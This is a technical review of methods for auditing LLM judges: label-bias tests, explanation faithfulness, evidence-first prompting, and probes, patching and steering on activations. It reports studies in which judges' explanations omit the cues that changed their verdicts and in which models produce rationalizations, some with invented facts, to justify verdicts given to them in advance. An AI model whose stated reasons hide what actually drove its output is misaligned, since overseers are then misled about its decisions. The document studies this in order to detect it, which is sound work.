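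The published rates cover all reasons, including those for verdicts that the label did not affect. Qwen mentioned dates often enough on ELI5 that it could have named the date in every pair where the date decided the outcome. An auditor should therefore count mentions separately for the pairs where the verdict flipped.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a mention. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared a keyword search and an LLM with human labels on 50 pieces of written reasoning. The keyword search was wrong on five, each time reporting an acknowledgement that was not there, and the LLM was wrong on one. But the LLM used by Zaman and Srivastava (2025) in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found only 31% of the real mentions, even though it agreed with human labels 80% of the time.

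All six judges in the larger study date from 2024 or 2025. Newer judges' explanations may mention the influence of labels more often, but there are still other influences to mention. Lukassen and colleagues found that citations and tone affected newer judges as much as older judges.

### One comparison under five sets of labels

In most of the tests by Tapwal and colleagues, one LLM wrote two paraphrased summaries of a document, and the judge saw them under five conditions:

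- No labels.
- "True" labels, which attribute candidate 1 to an LLM and candidate 2 to an older summarising program. (In these pairs the LLM had written both.)
- Reversed labels.
- Meaningless labels, which look credible but carry no information.
- Reversed labels, followed by the true ones and a second verdict.

The judges were five small open-weight models. The table shows how many times in 1,000 comparisons each judge picked candidate 1 when asked only for a verdict and a short explanation. The last column shows how often each judge changed its verdict after the correction.

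| Judge | No labels | True | Reversed | Meaningless | Changed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 | 83% |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 | 82% |

Tapwal and colleagues measure label-following as movement toward the candidate favoured by the label, divided by all movement away from the no-label results. Every judge scored 1.00 with true labels and about 0 with reversed ones. The counts show that the judges moved toward candidate 1 in both conditions. A judge that preferred candidate 1 whenever any labels appeared would get the same two scores, so the scores alone don't show that a judge follows correct labels and resists false ones.

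Half the difference between the true and reversed columns estimates the effect of the labels' content, which is 10 percentage points for Gemma, 5 for Llama and 0 for the other three. The average of the two columns exceeds the no-label column by 29 to 49 points, and this increase doesn't depend on which candidate has which label.

The cause of this larger shift is unclear. The labels may have made the judges prefer whichever summary came first, although the paper reports that the order was random. Or the labels may not have been swapped, because the appendix describes candidate 1 as labelled "LLM" even in the reversed condition. In that case, the judges may have followed the same label both times.

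The paper acknowledges that it reports no confidence intervals. With 1,000 independent pairs, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, so the large shifts are not due to chance. But a confidence interval would not show whether a judge was following the label or the side.

The corrections are also hard to interpret. Mistral always picked candidate 1, whether the labels were true or reversed, yet it changed 76% of its verdicts when the true labels replaced the reversed ones. It may have reconsidered because it was told that the labels had been wrong, as other judges did when challenged. Showing the same labels a second time would have been a control.

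### Whether the explanations changed

To measure changes in the explanations, Tapwal and colleagues took the cases in which a judge gave the same verdict with reversed labels as with none. They converted both explanations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculated

drift = (1 − cos) / 2,

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 for identical explanations. They report drift of 0.75 to 0.81 for all five judges. By this formula, the average similarity would have to be −0.5 or lower, which is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts. In their tests with padded summaries, drift was only 0.14 to 0.18. The higher figures would make more sense as the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines.

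Another score is the share of explanations that are closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label. It was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama and at most 0.10 for the rest. The paper treats Mistral and Llama as the most affected, but most of their explanations were still closer to the other label. Without the same score for explanations written with no labels, these figures can't show that the labels influenced the wording. An auditor who repeats this test should also compare explanations before and after a neutral rewording of the prompt.

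### Writing down the evidence first

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a procedure meant to stop a judge from choosing first and finding reasons later:

1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, with a quotation to support each note. It gives no scores or verdict.
2. The notes are now fixed, and the judge uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
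3. The scores are added up to rank the summaries, and the judge justifies the result from the notes.

With the evidence-first procedure, the labels hardly affected the verdicts. Most of the improvement came from ties, which the plain judge never declared although its prompt allowed them. With true labels, the five judges using the procedure declared ties in 4,437 of 5,000 comparisons (89%), which left few verdicts for a label to change. Two people who each checked 100 pairs marked 94 and 92 of them as ties, so a tie was usually the right answer here.

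The verdicts that were not ties also showed no sign that the judge followed the labels. Candidate 1 won 290 of 563 (52%) with true labels and 286 of 565 (51%) with reversed ones. These may have been the pairs with the clearest differences, where a label is least likely to sway the judge.

Encouraging ties is not enough by itself. Another prompt told the judges to consider the four criteria before deciding, but did not make them finalize their notes before scoring. They declared ties in 71% to 84% of comparisons without labels but in only 8% to 22% with true labels, where they mostly picked candidate 1 instead. Finalizing the notes first therefore seems to help, even though the judge can see the labels while writing the notes. Hiding the labels until the notes are final would be even safer.

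The study doesn't show how well the evidence-first judges detect real differences. The stricter tie prompt that Usami and colleagues tested made one judge miss many small differences, so an auditor should try the procedure on pairs with a known better answer before adopting it.

### Ruling against evidence the judge has listed

A judge's verdict may not follow its notes, even when the notes are good. Brown and colleagues found that agentic judges sometimes state the right conclusion and then defer to a reviewer's note. The judges in *Cherry-pick Override* had no such note, but they sometimes ruled against evidence they had listed themselves. The study used 150 claims from a fact-checking dataset, all labeled as having conflicting evidence. The judges gave verdicts both with and without listing the evidence, and the prompt told them not to reduce mixed evidence to a refutation.

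| Judge | One-sided verdicts without a list | One-sided verdicts with a list | Of these, own list had opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 18% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 22% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 39% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 22% | 25% | 13 of 37 |

When a judge ruled against evidence on its own list, it had typically listed two opposing items. A separate test suggests that writing the list did not cause the judge to notice the conflict. In a new conversation, the researcher asked each judge only whether the evidence pointed both ways, and required a quotation for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On claims where a one-sided verdict was correct, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two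 judges often failed to report conflicts that they had identified in their own verdicts, so we can conclude little about them from this test.

Listing the evidence made three of the four judges less one-sided. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on the conflicting claims, but it also wrongly called the evidence mixed on 11 more of the 100 clear-cut claims. Another judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave 14 fewer one-sided verdicts and did not make that error more often.

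Some of the one-sided verdicts may be defensible. One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. Many readers would still call the claim false. When two reviewers labelled 20 claims from the dataset, they did not agree that any of them was truly conflicting. The error rates are therefore uncertain, but an auditor can still use such lists to find verdicts that need a second look.

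### Why the probability of the verdict word reveals little

In *Cherry-pick Override*'s test of gpt-oss-120b, the probability of the word "conflicting" gave an auditor no sign that the judge was uncertain about its verdict. The model had to write its reasoning before its verdict. Across 279 replies, the verdict word had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. In the 57 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely words.

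By the time the judge stated its verdict, it had already written a paragraph leading to it, and the last word only copied the conclusion. A different paragraph could have led to a different verdict with the same near-certainty. When another provider ran the same model with the same prompts, also without random sampling, 22% of the verdicts were different. To estimate how settled a verdict is, an auditor should regenerate the whole reply several times, including the reasoning. Typed decision models don't have this problem because they write no reasoning.

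### Whether silence about a cue makes an explanation unfaithful

Many researchers call an explanation unfaithful if a cue changed the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava object that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. No short text can list everything that influenced a model, and what it does list may still have mattered. For example, a judge that sees the date "2025" on an answer might read it more charitably, find it clearer as a result, and cite clarity as its reason for picking it. Clarity would have contributed to the verdict, even though the explanation omits the date.

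According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), written reasoning can be necessary for an answer and still omit information from the prompt that mattered, and it can also predict the answer without causing it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) treats an unmentioned hint as proof only that the answer changed without acknowledgement, not that the model chose its answer first and made up the reasoning afterwards.

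Zaman and Srivastava gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the explanations did not mention it. The researchers then replaced those explanations with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so some of the explanations affected the answer even though they left out the hint.

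Their argument from repeated sampling is weaker. When Gemma 3 4B answered a question 16 times, the chance that at least one explanation mentioned the professor was close to 90%. This chance can never fall as samples are added, so its rise is weak evidence for their view that single explanations were merely incomplete. Even a model that mentioned the professor at random in 13% of its replies would reach 89% after 16. An auditor also usually has only one explanation to read.

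The reply rebuts the claim that reasoning has no effect on the verdict when it doesn't mention the cue, but it gives an auditor no way to detect an unmentioned cue. It also doesn't apply to the judges that gave their verdict before their reason in the experiments with dates and authors.

### Testing whether the verdict follows the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's influence passed through the written reasoning. For an LLM judge and an approving label, let P(l, r) be the probability of a pass, where l is 1 if the label is shown and r is 1 if the supplied reasoning is what the judge wrote with the label in view. Then

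direct effect = P(1, 0) − P(0, 0),

indirect effect = P(0, 1) − P(0, 0).

Suppose a judge passes a bad answer 10% of the time when it sees no label and its reasoning was written without one. If adding only the label raises the pass rate to 20%, and substituting only the reasoning written with the label raises it to 70%, the label works mainly by changing what the judge writes. The auditor can then compare the two pieces of reasoning and may find that the judge stopped mentioning a fault. With the professor hint, the indirect effect (the effect through the reasoning) was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

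In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) ran the test in both directions on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Such a model fills in all parts of its reply gradually, so a researcher can insert any part in advance and let the model complete the rest. Devasier first inserted a wrong verdict on each factual claim. The model wrote a justification that contradicted the verdict in 44% of cases and defended it in the other 56%, mostly through faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts.

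Devasier then held these justifications fixed, hid words such as "true" and "supported", and had the model fill in the verdict. The model was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when people had written the justifications. The verdict therefore depended heavily on the justification, although the model normally settled on a verdict before the justification was complete. The supplied justifications appear to include the 44% that supported the right answer, so the drop might have been larger if all of the supplied justifications had been misleading.

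An auditor can change one finding in a judge's reasoning, say from "step 4 is valid" to "step 4 is invalid", and have the judge continue from there to a verdict. If the verdict changes, it depends on the written reasoning. If it doesn't, the judge may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have corrected for the false finding.

### Using explanations to predict verdicts

An explanation can also be judged by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, showed five predictor models a question, another model's answer and a similar question, and had them predict its answer to the similar one. The predictors did this with and without the model's explanation. If A₀ is their accuracy without it and A₁ their accuracy with it, the gain is

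(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A rise from 80% to 84% is a gain of 20%.

Explanations from the 18 models tested, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave gains of 11% to 37%. They were more useful than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, a car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

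The test used medical, business and moral questions, so the figures may not carry over to judging. An auditor can run the same test on a judge using existing test pairs. Other models predict the judge's verdict on the second member of each pair, with and without seeing its explanation of the first.

Asking an LLM whether an explanation is correct is no substitute for this. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three LLM judges rate explanations of why a model had denied a request. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, and the ratings barely separated accurate explanations from inaccurate ones (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56). At least one judge, Luna, did much better (AUROC 0.97) when asked a more specific question, whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed.

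## What a judge's activations show

A judge's written reasons can leave out what influenced its verdict, so researchers also examine its activations. These are the numbers that each layer of a language model computes for every token (a word or part of a word) as the model reads a text. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers, and each produces 4,096 numbers per token. When a judge is about to write "A" or "B", the last layer's activations determine the probability of each letter.

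A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. To test whether a judge's activations contain information about which of two answers is longer, a researcher could record the activations h for several hundred pairs, then fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high when answer A is longer. If the probe is right on new pairs, the activations contain information about which answer is longer.

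Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. A researcher could run a judge on an answer first with an approving label and then without it, and replace one layer's activations in the second run with those from the first. If the second run's verdict changes from fail to pass, the copied activations were enough to cause the change.

Steering changes the judge's activations h to h + αv, where v is a fixed list of numbers called a direction and α sets the strength. The direction might be the average difference between the judge's activations with and without the label. A researcher can also remove a direction by replacing h with h − (h·v)v, where v has length 1, so that the activations no longer vary along v.

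### Information the judge has and information it uses

A probe can find information in a judge's activations that has no effect on the verdict. For example, the activations may reveal which answer is longer even if the judge ignores length. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) therefore separates three claims: that a probe can tell from a judge's activations which answer is better, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information the probe found. The paper's experiments support the first two claims but leave the third open.

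For the first claim, they used the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better is the worse one. The verdicts of 50 open-weight judges agreed with the human labels on 45.6% of pairs, even after averaging over both orders of the answers. Probes on the same judges' activations agreed with the labels on 84.6%. Length could explain much of the probes' accuracy, because picking the shorter answer is right on 79.9% of these pairs. After they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

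The activations therefore contain information about quality that the verdicts often don't reflect. This doesn't mean the judges "knew" the right answer, because the probes learned from human labels which information to use, and the judges had no such labels. A probe trained on one benchmark generally failed on another. On two benchmarks where length barely predicts which answer is better, probes beat the raw verdicts by only one or two percentage points.

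*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) used probes to predict which verdicts would reverse if the order of the answers were swapped. Four small judges each wrote brief reasoning, a confidence score and a verdict on 534 pairs from JudgeBench. Probes on the activations just before the verdict had AUROCs from 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.85 for Qwen3-8B. A classifier that used the judge's stated confidence, the scores behind its verdict, the answers' lengths and the judge's choice had AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.78. The probes reached 0.69 to 0.85 on MT-Bench without retraining.

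Such a probe might let an auditor skip some second runs, although Shaik and colleagues did not test a rule for choosing which ones. They write that their results "demonstrate predictive signal but not causal use". Verdicts on close pairs reverse more often, so the probe may just be detecting that a pair is close, which would reveal little about how order affects the verdict.

### A direction built from surface edits

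*Inside the Unfair Judge* (July 2026) looked for directions that correspond to particular biases. It started with 4,500 answers, which judges scored from 1 to 10, and added seven kinds of cue to them. The internal experiments used three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. For each cue, the procedure was roughly this:

1. Record the judge's activations at the last token of the prompt, with and without the cue.
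2. Keep the pairs in which the cue moved the score by at least two points in the expected direction.
3. Summarise the differences in activations as a single direction, for example by a kind of average.
4. Add the direction while the judge scores unedited answers, or subtract it while the judge scores edited ones.

The table shows how many points the distribution of Llama's scores moved after the researchers wrote a negative cue into the text or steered the judge without changing the text.

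| Cue | Cue written in the text | Steering with its own direction | Steering with other cues' directions | Steering with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reviewers disliked the answer | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| The author is an extremist | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| The claims lack citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Nobody has reviewed the answer | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

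Random directions of the same size had little effect, so the result depends on the direction, not just on disturbing the model. Other cues' directions had about two fifths of the effect, so the directions may share a component that lowers scores. This would be unsurprising, since the researchers built the directions from pairs with large changes in score.

Subtracting the direction from edited answers undid 52% to 62% of the change in scores for three cues, and 45% to 54% on answers the researchers had not used to find the direction. Asking a language model to rewrite the answers neutrally undid only 9% to 15%.

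Steering moved the scores about twice as far as the written cues because the researchers searched for the steering strength with the largest effect, provided that at least 93% of the outputs were still valid scores and the ranking of answers was disturbed no more than by a change to the text. The table therefore shows how far the direction can move scores, but not how much of a written cue's effect normally passes through it. The researchers make the same distinction and do not claim that the direction is the judge's only route to a biased score.

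The directions also helped predict bias on new questions. A simple classifier predicted which answers would lose at least one point, with an AUROC of 0.82 on three benchmarks left out of its training. A language model that read only the text reached 0.63. The classifier was tested on the same seven kinds of cue it was trained on, so it might miss other kinds.

A more complex classifier detected negative cues with an AUROC of 0.97 but predicted whether the score would fall with an AUROC of only 0.84. A cue can therefore be detectable in the activations even when it has not changed the score.

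### Where in the network the verdict changes

Mukherjee and Sitaram used patching to find how early in the network a change in activations can change the verdict. At each of ten depths in 41 judges, they copied in activations from a run with the two answers swapped. For each judge, they recorded the earliest depth at which this changed the verdict on more than half of the pairs. The median was 58% of the way through the network.

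They also applied each model's final output step to its earlier activations, to find where these first gave the eventual verdict. The median depth was 91%. Patching worked at an earlier layer than this readout in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. The middle layers seem to hold information that later layers can already use but that the output step can't yet turn into a verdict.

The 58% is approximate because the researchers tested only ten depths and 8 to 12 pairs per judge. It also mostly describes verdicts that depend on the texts rather than their order, because if a judge picks the first slot in both orders, copying activations from the swapped run normally won't change its choice. When judges scored single answers against a rubric, patching changed the result only at 90% to 100% of the model's depth.

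A common shortcut is to rank a model's components by how much each adds directly to the output, without intervening on them. In these judges, that ranking had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effect of switching the components off. The ranking leaves out effects that pass through later components, and those indirect effects made up 82% of the biased effect. An auditor who wants to locate a bias therefore needs to intervene on the components.

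Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, investigated why the same judge can give one verdict as a rating and a conflicting one as a label such as "yes". In five open models, they traced the connections that mattered for each format. For both formats, the models used shared components in the middle and late layers, but different ones near the output. A judge could therefore assess the work the same way both times and still give conflicting verdicts.

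To test whether the shared components were specific to judging, Feldhus and colleagues switched them off, and the models' ability to judge collapsed. In four of the five models, factual knowledge generally suffered less than when the researchers switched off the same number of random components. But Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical questions still fell from 78% to 48% (random removals lowered it to 20%), so the shared components are evidently used for more than judging.

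### Removing a bias may not improve the verdicts

Once researchers have located a bias, they can try to remove it. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that position bias depended partly on a few attention heads, components that move information between tokens. Switching off these heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others.

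Removing a single direction for length from each judge's activations lowered the measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, which suggests a slight overcorrection. Agreement with human labels did not change, so removing a judge's reliance on length evidently doesn't make it rely on quality instead. Steering along the bias directions flipped about 67% of verdicts, which shows that these directions can affect the output.

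Steering a judge with a direction from its activations can also remove good verdicts along with bad ones. In *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three other models voted on which summary was better. The researchers computed a direction from the difference between the judge's activations on biased and unbiased choices, and used it to steer the judge.

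With authorship hidden, steering reversed 97% of Llama's wrong choices of its own summary, 87% of its correct choices of its own summary, and only 23% of its correct choices of GPT-3.5's. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions. A simpler explanation is that steering along this direction mostly pushes the judge toward the other model's summary, whichever is better. If Llama had picked its own summary 100 times and been right 60 times, steering would correct about 39 wrong verdicts and make about 52 correct ones wrong.

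### Answers that a probe can read before the reasoning

Many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, but that reasoning may not affect the verdict. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this on five small Gemma and Qwen models, using yes/no questions such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. None of the questions involved judging another model's answer, so the results may not carry over to LLM judges.

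On three of the four tasks, probes usually predicted the final answer from activations before the reasoning began, with an AUROC above 0.9. They did worse on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), where written reasoning generally helped the models most. Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than steering in random directions. In one case, a model had correctly called a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw implausible. After steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible.

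Cox and colleagues added the direction at every token the model wrote, including the answer. Some of the effect may therefore have come from pushing the model directly toward the word for "yes" or "no". Stopping the steering just before the answer would separate this from the effect on the text that came before it. On the one reasoning model they tested, steering rarely changed the answer.

A model's reasoning can still change an answer that a probe predicted in advance. On questions about anachronisms, the probes were almost perfect (0.99 to 1.00), but when the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with reasoning for the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers. If judges behave the same way, their written reasoning could affect the verdict even when a probe can predict it early.

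### What this adds to behavioural tests

Test pairs show whether a cue changes a judge's verdicts, and activations can help to show how. The invented judge that passed 90% of bad answers with an approving label might miss the fault, or it might find the fault and pass the answer anyway. To investigate, the auditor could train a probe to detect the fault from the judge's activations on unlabelled answers, then apply it to the same answers with the label. If the probe stops working, the label may be interfering with the judge's check for the fault. If it still works, the auditor could patch in activations from the unlabelled run to find the layers where the label takes effect. The probe's results would not be conclusive, because it might be detecting something that merely accompanies the fault.

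A direction found from surface edits reflects any flaws in those edits. The human raters in *Inside the Unfair Judge* saw no loss of quality on average, but the researchers built the directions only from pairs whose scores changed a lot, and faulty edits may be more common among those pairs. If shortening an answer sometimes removed a useful explanation, the "length" direction could partly represent missing content. People would need to check the selected pairs separately.

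Steering can also push a model into states that no ordinary prompt would produce. When Cox and colleagues used strong steering, more outputs became unreadable, and even random directions changed up to about half of the answers in some models, as random guessing would. A test should therefore include random directions of the same size and keep steering strengths within the range that real cues produce. Like a test of any other remedy, it should also include edits to the evidence.

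Outsiders can't run any of these tests on closed models because they have no access to the activations. *Inside the Unfair Judge* measured GPT-4.1's reactions to cues but could not examine their internal causes. An open model is only a rough substitute. After the researchers aligned the activations of their three open judges, the directions for the same cue had a similarity of 0.47 to 0.62 between models (1 means identical, 0 unrelated). Outside auditors of a closed judge have to rely on behavioural tests unless the developer runs the internal tests and publishes the results.
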